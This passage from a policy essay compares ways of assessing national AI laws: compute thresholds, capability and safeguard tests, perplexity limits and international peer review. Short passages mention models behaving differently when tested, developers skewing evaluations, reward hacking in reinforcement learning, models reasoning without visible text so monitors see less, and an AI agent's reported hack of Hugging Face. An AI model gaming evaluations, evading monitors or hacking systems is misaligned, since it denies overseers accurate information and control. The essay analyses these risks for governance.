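The second study, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), comes from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. It covers 24 countries, including the United States and China, and measures how ready each is to govern advanced AI. The researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute. They then applied published rules to convert the answers into a tier from S (the best) to D on each of 22 indicators. The study does not combine the tiers into a score or a ranking.

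About two-thirds of the countries reached one of the top two tiers for setting standards, a little over 40 percent did for independent verification, and only about a quarter did for reporting incidents and near misses. High-income countries did better overall.

The rules for the tiers can rank a country with very little AI law above one with a comprehensive law. On the indicator for laws, a country gets an A if it has at least one kind of AI rule and a regulator has taken some action on a specific AI product. A bill a government has merely submitted to parliament counts as a rule, and a regulator's meeting with a company about one chatbot counts as an action. A country with only these two things would get an A, while one with a comprehensive law in force and binding duties for general-purpose models would get a B if it had no cases yet. The study describes both top tiers as "relatively stable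 arrangements", so its headline figures may include countries with very little law.

On the credibility test, the World Internet Conference study does better on reproducibility. Two reviewers with the same documents would usually give the same answers, and the rules would then assign the same tier. But the method is close to the checklist that measures nothing useful. The study also has a conflict of interest, because two of its three leaders work at Chinese institutions, Chinese developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed to it, and China is one of the countries it assesses.

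Schwab and colleagues measure who has to do what and with what legal force, which is more relevant, but their method requires more judgment. Each jurisdiction had one main researcher, and AI tools helped extract much of the text and translate documents in four languages that the team did not read well. The instruments and definitions are public, but the records of individual provisions behind the main results are available only on request. The team also built its categories partly from the AI Act and concedes that this helps explain why the EU covers them most completely. A team that started from Korea's law would probably have drawn the categories differently.

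Both studies could keep up with changes in the law, since Schwab and colleagues maintain a live database and save dated versions of it, and the World Internet Conference plans a yearly report. The studies share 13 countries, so each team could apply its method to the other's evidence for those countries, an easy check that neither study includes. Any disagreements would show how much of each result comes from the method.

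### Whether to start before the standard is ready

Supporters of an early start can point to Basel, where reviews have helped to improve the standard. Assessors ask banks which provisions they find hard to interpret, and the published report includes an annex of unclear points that the assessors referred to the Basel Committee. An early review of AI laws would quickly raise such questions. It might show that Illinois and the EU both require "independent" outsiders but disagree on whether a firm that also advises the developer qualifies, a difference that drafters could easily miss without real laws in front of them.

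Waiting also has a drawback, because countries are writing laws now that will be harder to change later. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents the Code as a step toward a global standard because it covers the whole cycle of risk management and leading developers have signed it.

Opponents reply that nobody yet knows which methods work. The Code describes finding the best ways to make these models safe as an evolving challenge. If reviewers graded countries on whether they required today's tests, governments would write those tests into law, and companies would have less reason to develop better ones. Wasi and colleagues, who favour standards, warn that large companies can capture them and that compliance costs can shut out smaller firms.

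US state laws give this objection some support. CSIS suggests that California's law had a lock-in effect, with the New York and Massachusetts bills moving quickly toward the same narrow disclosure rules once it passed. This happened without peer review, and a published grade would have added to the pressure to conform. But Illinois still added its audit requirement, so a common template does not stop a government from going further.

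Basel avoids some of this danger by leaving out any standard that is under revision or in consultation. That rule would not work well for AI, where a good standard might be under revision most of the time. The EU Code has a different problem. It requires many measures to be "state of the art", and the meaning of that phrase could change while the wording stayed the same. A country that passed a review in 2027 could therefore fall short in 2028 without changing its law.

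The objection is strongest for testing methods and much weaker for the other parts of a law. Governments do not need a settled science of evaluation to decide whether developers must publish a framework, keep to it, and protect employees who report dangers, so reviewers could grade those parts now. For evaluation, reviewers could check only whether the law requires developers to test for severe risks and show the results to someone independent. They could describe the testing methods without grading them. A standard for laws could also adopt a safeguard from the Code, which says that developers who achieve equal or better safety by other means deserve recognition for it. Governments could get the same recognition, provided they had to supply the evidence.

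## Measuring how much a gap between two AI laws matters

Once reviewers have a standard, they can list where a country's law falls short of it, but deciding how much each gap matters is harder. Basel assessors recalculate a bank's capital ratio without the lenient rule, so they can compare a lenient rule on mortgages in one country with a lenient rule on derivatives in another. AI safety has no common unit like the capital ratio. For example, Illinois will require a yearly audit and California doesn't, while California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and Illinois gives them 72 hours. Nobody can measure how much either difference affects safety, or say which matters more.

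Basel assessors also ask whether a deviation gives a country's banks an unfair advantage, and reviewers of AI laws could estimate that advantage in money. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.025 percent for one that earns $20 billion, so a reviewer could call the advantage of skipping it limited. But a cheap audit might still be the check that catches a dangerous model. A rule's cost is a poor guide to its value for safety, and a reviewer who considered only cost would conclude that most safety rules hardly matter.

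### Which models each law covers

Reviewers can count the models each law covers, because a law protects people only from the models it applies to. The European Parliament's short guide *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, though the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The state laws start at 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers above $500 million in annual revenue.

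The ten models in this example are invented. "Dangerous" means that the model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

| Model | Training compute | Developer's revenue | Share of all use | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10^26 | $20 billion | 12% | Yes |
| B | 1.5 × 10^26 | $400 million | 1% | No |
| C | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion | 30% | Yes |
| D | 6 × 10^25 | $30 billion | 25% | Yes |
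| E | 4 × 10^25 | $30 billion | 10% | No |
| F | 2 × 10^25 | $2 billion | 6% | No |
| G | 1.2 × 10^25 | $100 million | 3% | No |
| H | 8 × 10^24 | $20 billion | 9% | Yes |
| I | 5 × 10^24 | $50 million | 3% | No |
| J | 1 × 10^24 | $50 million | 1% | No |

| Rule | Models missed | Use missed | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption (10^25) | 3 of 10 | 13% | 1 of 4 |
| State laws (10^26) | 8 of 10 | 87% | 3 of 4 |
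| State laws' heavier duties (10^26 and $500 million) | 9 of 10 | 88% | 3 of 4 |

The EU's line looks worse by count than by use because few people use two of the three models it misses. Measuring use overlooks any model that only its developer's staff can run, however capable it is, because it has no public use. The last column is closest to what a reviewer wants to know, but filling it in requires testing the models.

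Now suppose that better methods let developers build the same ten models with a third of the compute. The EU's line would miss five models and 22 percent of use. The state laws would cover none of them, because even model A's compute would fall to 8 × 10^25. The models would be as dangerous as before, and the text of the laws would be the same.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer rewards a partly trained model for good answers. California's law also counts that stage, so the figure can be compared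 with the law's threshold. Kaplan also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post.

Anthropic did not name the models above the threshold. One commenter on the forum post guesses that they include Anthropic's strongest families, Mythos and Fable. If so, the state laws cover the company's most capable models and miss many of those just behind them, so the gap is smaller than the word "most" suggests.

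Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish thinks the gap has already mattered. He said that relying on 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this, because developers usually keep their compute figures secret. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for recommending a rule that would burden it more than its rivals, although his statement also advertises its efficiency.

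David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models use about a hundred times more compute than that, and that the threshold would burden small developers to the benefit of rich ones. His figure of 10^27 may fit some companies' largest models, but not most of Anthropic's. The worry about small firms is reasonable, and a revenue test like the one in the state laws would address most of it.

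CSIS counts about fifteen models between the EU's compute line and the state laws' higher line, and three above both. By that count, the state laws miss about 83 percent of the models that the EU presumes to be risky. The count rests on outside estimates of compute, which Anthropic now says are too high for its own models. But even if eight of the fifteen fall below the EU's line and all three stay above the states' line, the state laws would still miss seven models out of ten. A reviewer could therefore report that the state laws miss most of these models without knowing the exact compute of any of them.

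### Dangerous-capability tests

Coverage shows which models a law applies to. To learn whether the law makes those models safer, a reviewer also has to measure results, and testing for dangerous capabilities is the obvious way to do that.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a core sequence of the steps an attack would need, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. Some developers' safety frameworks list in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without safeguards, so a test result can trigger a decision.

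These tests need human participants, so the groups tend to be small and the results noisy. Suppose 5 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 9 of 20 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about minus 9 to plus 49, so the model could provide no help or a great deal. With 200 novices in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 11 and 29 points, but few developers will want to recruit 400 people for every new model.

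Tests that only the model takes are cheaper, but they become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a widely used question set. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so legitimate scores cannot go much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

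A developer that wants a reassuring result can make dangerous capabilities harder to detect by giving the model fewer attempts, no tools and poor instructions, or by choosing volunteers so skilled that the model has little to add. Models may also behave differently during tests than in ordinary use. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, argued in a 2025 call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expect of them.

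A capability test measures how much danger there is to control, so a country with weak AI companies would score low even without any AI law. A reviewer can use the results to decide which gaps deserve attention, but should not treat a low score as a sign of good regulation.

### Safeguard tests

Safeguard tests come closer to measuring what a law is meant to achieve. Experts try to make a model do something its developer has blocked, such as giving instructions for a weapon, and record how often they succeed or how many hours they need.

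Even if all 300 of the testers' attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, about 10,000 of a million similar attempts by users would succeed. The result also depends on how skilled the testers are, and a good score can become worthless as soon as somebody publishes a new technique.

A developer can raise the score by training the model to resist the particular attacks the testers use. Reviewers can limit this by keeping some attacks secret. A developer can also make the model refuse anything that mentions biology, which blocks attacks but also harmless requests such as a student's homework questions. Reviewers can limit this by measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests. A shared test would at least subject every developer's model to the same attacks, as the Basel Committee's 2013 studies gave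 banks the same borrowers to assess.

### Incident rates

Of these measures, only incident counts record actual harm, and severe incidents are rare. If a country has no severe incidents in the first year of its law, the true rate could still be as high as three a year.

Comparing two countries takes longer still. Suppose severe incidents happen once a year on average under one country's law and once every two years under another's. It would take about 24 years of records for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for believing that a difference is real. At least one of the laws would probably change before then.

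Less severe incidents are common enough to count, but a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more of them, and a law that defines incidents broadly will collect more reports. A government could therefore halve its incident rate by narrowing its definition. It is also unclear which country should answer for an incident. When an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), a reviewer might have attributed it to the country where OpenAI trained the model, where it ran the agent or where the damage occurred.

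Near misses would give more data than accidents. A reviewer could compare how quickly developers under each law reported near misses and what they fixed afterward. The law influences these responses more directly than it influences the number of accidents.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and requires no human testers.

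A language model builds text piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the pieces that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. Suppose a model gave the next two pieces of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, so the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been guessing between four equally likely options each time. Pachocki treats prediction and compression as the same skill, since a program that predicts a text well needs to store less to reproduce it.

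Developers measure this after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) summarises Pachocki's proposal that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

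The measure is useful because it sums up broad ability in one number, does not reach a ceiling as quickly as question sets do, and is available before the riskier stage of training begins. It also shows changes that a yearly review could miss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

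Loss is harder to compare across companies, because OpenAI measures it on a sample of its own code while Anthropic uses different data and units. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score nearly the same on a broad index of capabilities, 177.4 and 176.4, but their published losses are 0.243 and 0.761. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models split text into pieces differently, which changes the score, and that OpenAI concedes its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Reviewers could fix some of these problems by running every model on the same secret text and dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of pieces.

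### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and has published Anthropic's own figures. His quarrel is with using it as a limit.

He first argues that loss doesn't capture anything that happens in reinforcement learning. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The capability scores below are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

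| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three of Anthropic's Sonnet models have the same loss of 0.279 but scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

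In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov finds that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a perplexity cap could at most halve the pace of progress, but Ivanov warns that this is far from certain.

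Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no harm to its business. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let its test text drift away from its training text. Customers would not notice, because they do not choose models by pretraining loss. A bank that shrinks its trading before a reporting date, by contrast, gives up some business. Kaplan thinks a capability index is harder to fake, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

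That is true of products on sale but less true of models in the laboratory. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for its best released model. Customers could not tell if a developer ran the index on an unreleased model with weak settings. Settings matter even when everyone is honest. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic ran the index on its own models in their best internal configuration and on OpenAI's in their public one.

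The last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to use much heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise the reward instead of doing the task as intended, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments in which that can happen. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through the same later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better, fell as model size increased, from 3.19 for the smallest to 3.10, 2.79 and then 2.67 for the largest.

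Four models are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. On the other side, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which is a risk because it leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that monitors improve along with the models they monitor. He may be right, but he gives no figures that settle the question.

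The first two objections are enough to rule out perplexity as a grade for a country's law. It measures capability, which is also the basic problem with the tests on volunteers, and a regulator would have to trust each company's calculations. A reviewer could still use a company's loss curve to judge how soon a gap will matter. Kaplan proposes combining a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Of the three, the evasion tests are the most informative about safety.

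### Criteria for gaps without a number

The first five criteria below adapt those that Basel assessors use for deviations they cannot measure. Outside scrutiny replaces market discipline, which is investors' ability to spot and punish a risky bank. Reversibility has no Basel counterpart.

1. **Scope.** How many of the most capable models does the gap affect, and how much of their use? Models that developers run only internally should count, even though their public use is zero.
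2. **Developers affected.** A gap that touches one company at the frontier can matter more than one that touches twenty companies far behind it.
3. **Effect on finding and limiting danger.** Would the missing rule have led somebody to discover a hazard, or given somebody the power to stop it? A missing line on a form does neither.
4. **Extent.** Has the country left out the provision, or adopted part of it? Under the Basel approach a company's voluntary practice earns no credit.
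5. **Outside scrutiny.** Does the gap keep customers, insurers, researchers or other governments from noticing a problem?
6. **Reversibility.** Could anybody undo the harm? A bank can raise new capital after a loss, but a developer cannot take back a model that thousands of people have copied.

Another rule worth borrowing from the Basel Committee's Handbook is that assessors count a deviation in every component it affects. A narrow coverage line is one such deviation, because it limits every duty in the law. In the invented example, Illinois would require an audit of model A alone, so a reviewer who gave Illinois full marks for audits and a low mark only for coverage would overrate its audit requirement.

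California's law, for example, does not require an audit, so every large developer it covers, including most of the leading ones, checks its own compliance. But developers must publish their frameworks and disclose any use of outside evaluators, which gives outsiders something to examine. A careful reviewer could call the gap significant, or limited if they gave more weight to publication. Illinois's first audits will not settle the question until after 2028, when their reports will show what auditors catch that companies miss.

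### How far ahead to look

The three-year horizon that Basel assessors use suits banks, whose loan books change slowly.

Three years is too long for AI. At the start of 2026, a reviewer projecting OpenAI's old trend forward three years would have expected the loss to fall by 0.066. At the new rate, it falls that far in about five months. Anthropic's figures show a similar change of pace. Its strongest internal model gained 10.5 points on the capability index between August and November 2026, as much as its released Sonnet models gained in the eight months from June 2024 to February 2025. Internal and released models are not strictly comparable, and ten points near the top of an index may not represent the same improvement as ten points lower down. Even with these caveats, a forecast for 2029 would be guesswork.

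Twelve months is a better horizon for the grade because it is long enough to include several new models from each leading company and short enough for reviewers to base their scenarios on existing models, including internal ones if they have access to them.

The drawback is that a warning twelve months ahead would often come too late for a legislature to act on it. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will take effect about 19 months after the legislature passed it. Reviewers could therefore describe the gaps they expect to open over two or three years without letting them affect the grade. A short horizon also leaves out later improvements, so a review finished in December 2026 would give Illinois no credit yet for an audit that begins in 2028.

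### What reviewers could grade now

| Subject | Treatment today | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Grade in broad bands | The result survives large errors in the compute estimates |
| Missing or partial duties | Grade with the six criteria | The text is public, though judgment decides the size of the gap |
| Effect on competition | Grade from compliance costs | Companies can supply the costs, and reviewers can compare them with revenue |
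| Capability and safeguard tests | Describe, with the method and the margin of error | Results depend on how hard the testers try |
| Incident rates | Describe, along with the definition used | Severe incidents are too rare, and reporting habits differ |
| Perplexity | Describe each company's trend | Companies measure it on different data |

The Basel scale would need a change too. Its four grades separate limited, significant and severe impacts, which is hard even when reviewers have capital ratios to work from. For AI, the evidence supports a coarser scale that records whether a law has the safeguard, has part of it, or lacks it. Reviewers could publish their view of materiality alongside that result as a written judgment, with the scenarios behind it. They could turn that judgment into a grade once two teams working separately agreed on the materiality of most of the gaps.

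## Who could review AI regimes, with what access and how often

Officials could already give AI laws a rough grade, but no organisation has that job. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for one. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would have to follow the resulting rules.

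### A certificate for countries

The plan works in five steps, the last of them optional.

1. Governments agree on minimum rules. In the authors' example, a government would license every model trained with more than 10^24 operations, every company that trains such models, and every data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each government writes the rules into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
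3. The organisation checks both the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, and certifies the jurisdiction if both are good enough.
4. Certified governments refuse imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified places. They can also stop exporting advanced chips there.
5. A government has to put these trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate.

The fifth step is the cleverest. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually harms the punisher too, so each government hopes that another will do it. If the restrictions are already law everywhere, punishment happens by default, and a government that wants to spare an ally has to change its law. But fewer governments would sign up at the start. Trager and colleagues also warn that the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

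The idea of auditing governments comes from ICAO and the International Maritime Organization, which do so in much the same way. Ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that fall short. The check on whether laws work in practice comes from FATF.

Officials can stop a plane when it lands or a ship when it docks, but an AI model reaches its users over the internet. A customs officer also can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than goods and expect that export controls would have to develop further.

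A bigger problem is that the penalty would work best against the countries that matter least. If European and Asian governments founded the organisation and the United States failed the review, the founders would have to cut their own companies off from most of the best models, so they would probably find a reason to issue the certificate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead proposes barring countries without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. The supply is easy to control because many steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies in the world. But the United States and a few allies control that supply, so nobody could use it against Washington. Belfield also concedes that his plan would be much less useful if better algorithms let developers use less computing power. Anthropic's disclosure that it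 trained some frontier models with under 10^26 operations suggests that this is happening.

Governments have begun the second step since 2023, with laws in the EU, South Korea and three American states. The EU's compute threshold is ten times the plan's, and the states' threshold is a hundred times the plan's. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the structure of the new organisation within six months of a global summit. Several summits have taken place since, but the organisation does not exist. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China for strategic reasons, not as a penalty for weak safety rules.

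Researchers have since proposed other routes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that government AI safety institutes oversee audits of developers, with the authority to pause a project if the risks are unacceptable. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a World Internet Conference report co-led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the 2023 authors, recommends a framework centred on the United Nations.

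### Who could do the work now

The network of government AI institutes has the most relevant skills. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

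The network's members have run joint tests since it began. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same three sets of questions and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in its answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the method. Later exercises tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages and explored how to evaluate AI agents. The Australian government's account of the language exercise names every member except the United States. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests and making results comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

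None of this involves judging a law. Most of the institutes are also not regulators, so their staff have little experience of enforcement. The American member is a federal institute, but the American laws worth reviewing are state laws. The federal government has told its agencies to challenge such laws, so it might refuse to let foreign officials review California's, or it might welcome a poor review. The institute also said in February 2026 that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST (2026)). Every member presumably does the same for its own country, so a government that wants a credible certificate would not choose these institutes to write it.

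The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, has the opposite strengths. It already runs peer reviews on other subjects, such as laws against bribing foreign officials. Since 2025 it has also published companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code. The companies describe their own practices and the OECD does not grade them, so the answers are closer to a self-assessment table than to a review.

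Shankar argues in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* that the Hiroshima process could grow as FATF did, from a G7 project to a body that includes China. He acknowledges that FATF's lists hurt countries because banks react to them, whereas in AI, governments would have to limit a country's access to models or cloud computing, and the G7 countries would first need to agree on much more than they do now. The OECD could probably take over the legal half of a review fairly soon if governments asked it to, but it would need the institutes for the technical half.

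A UN body would have the widest membership and is the only candidate that includes both the United States and China. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The UN now has a scientific panel, which is supposed to give all countries the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue, which gives them all a say. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres wants to use both to reach common baselines for the most advanced systems.

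Neither body reviews countries. ICAO shows that a UN agency can audit governments, but Trager and colleagues think the great powers' interests are much further apart on AI than on aviation. A year is also very little time, since bank supervisors who had worked together for decades took about a year to review one country.

That leaves a small club, and the nearest thing to one is the group that signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's page, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, so some signatures may have come late. The United States, China, Google and Meta did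 not sign, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussion.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. On incidents, they promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism "would help". Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and it contains no deadline or shared limit on risk. But it leaves room for one government to accept another's standard as equivalent, because companies are to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities".

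A club could start quickly, and its members would trust one another with more information. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major players would be enough to begin with. The Paris signatories are not major players in that sense, because the leading companies are American and the US government stayed out.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Before that, economic officials had discussed sharing information about risks and early warnings. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the presidents' summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. A channel like this is for emergencies, and neither government has offered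 to let the other assess its laws. Each could still learn through it that something has gone wrong in the other's industry, which is often when a review is most needed.

The most practical arrangement today would be for a club of countries to ask the OECD to compare their laws and ask AI safety institutes to check the technical claims. This arrangement would leave out China, and reviewers might have to assess American states from their published documents alone.

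### Rivals and customers as reviewers

Assessors in a Basel review come from countries with large banks, but most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. A team reviewing the United States would therefore consist of officials from China and from countries whose companies and ministries rely on American models. The Chinese officials would have a reason to be harsh, and the others might be lenient to protect their access to those models. If the review were limited to members of NAAIMES, the reviewers would come from the nine members other than the United States, all of which rely on American models.

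Drawing reviewers by lot from a roster would stop anyone from picking a friendly team, but it wouldn't correct a lopsided roster. If 12 of the 30 officials on a roster came from EU countries, a random team of five would have an EU majority about 30 percent of the time. The Basel team that graded the United States in 2014 had such a majority, so the lottery would be a modest improvement. Limiting each bloc to two members per team would prevent these majorities. The organisers should also leave out officials from any jurisdiction that is awaiting its own grade or negotiating an equivalence decision with the country under review.

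Some conditions that experts want for companies' outside evaluators would also suit reviewers of AI laws. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about placing independent testers inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, to accept no reward that depends on their findings, and to be free to publish their disagreements with one another. For governments, the equivalent of such a reward is a trade deal that depends on the grade. A right to publish disagreement would matter even more, because an official from a customer country who thought the grade too generous could put that on record without having to persuade the other reviewers.

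These rules reduce the bias, but they can't remove countries' dependence on foreign models. Reviewers from a country that uses American models for its health service know that a dispute with the United States could harm their country, no matter who appointed them.

### Evidence that nobody wants to share

To judge whether a regulator does its job, reviewers need to see some of what the regulator has seen. That can include a company's training methods, and test results that would help someone build a weapon.

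Trager and colleagues would keep most company secrets within each country. The national regulator would inspect its own companies, and the international organisation would inspect the regulator. They admit that this solves only part of the problem, because a good standard can itself depend on secrets. Setting a compute threshold, for example, requires knowing how much developers can now do with a given amount of computing power, and companies hide large improvements in efficiency. As a partial solution, they suggest that a regulator could estimate efficiency from the compute a model used and its test scores, without learning how the developer achieved it.

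For the remaining secrets, Trager and colleagues look to the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example. The agency began to accept intelligence from governments after the 1991 Gulf War, when secret nuclear sites in Iraq came to light. Only a few staff could see the intelligence, they signed confidentiality agreements, and some governments briefed the director general in private. The agency also kept its own ability to check the intelligence it received. Trager and colleagues still expect the leading states to withhold some information that should be shared in the public interest.

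Confidential sharing of test results could work similarly. Suppose a developer has told its home regulator that its model gives no real help with biological weapons, and the regulator has accepted this. The reviewers write their own test and keep it secret. The home country's institute runs it, and a second country's institute repeats it on the same model with its own settings. Each sends the reviewers its scores and a description of its method. If the results contradict the developer, the reviewers learn that the regulator accepted a doubtful claim, which they could not have learned from reading the law.

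The network's pilot in 2024 showed that three institutes can coordinate a test like this. But they used Llama 3.1, which anybody can download, and harmless questions on subjects like school mathematics. Testing a closed model with questions about pathogens would be far harder, because every additional institute is another place where a leak could happen. Canada's institute has proposed a sensible rule, described by UK AISI, that evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous data and the tricks they used to get around safeguards.

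Secrecy makes a review less credible because outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. A second team with the same access could repeat it, and the published report could state whether the two teams agreed. Readers would still have to trust people they can't check, but this would be better than the EU's confidential questionnaires on foreign bank rules, which no second team checks.

### Too few people

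People who understand both AI models and regulation are rare, and companies pay them better than governments do. The EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models with a team of 36, as Stan reported in 2026.

Suppose an AI review takes ten people, about as many as a Basel review of capital rules, for three months each. Reviewing ten jurisdictions every two years would then take 12.5 full-time staff, a third of that EU team. Officials in the jurisdiction under review would also have to spend time on it.

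Pooling staff would help small countries most. Trager and colleagues would let a government ask the international organisation to monitor its companies directly, while the government kept the power to punish them. They compare this with the help ICAO arranges for weak aviation authorities. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. The pooled staff should not also grade the countries they help, because they would be judging the results of their own work.

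Reviewers could also save effort by using existing evidence. If companies let in independent evaluators on the terms of the September letter, a review team could read their reports and check whether the regulator had acted on them. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to identify the decision their work will inform and begin with light tests, an approach that would also suit review teams. For example, a team that finds no legal duty to test models does not need a pathogen expert to assess the law.

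### Laws that change yearly and models that change in weeks

A review that takes a year can describe a law accurately but miss changes in the models the law regulates. For example, a threshold that covered every leading model when the review began might cover only half of them by publication. The work should therefore be split into several smaller reviews.

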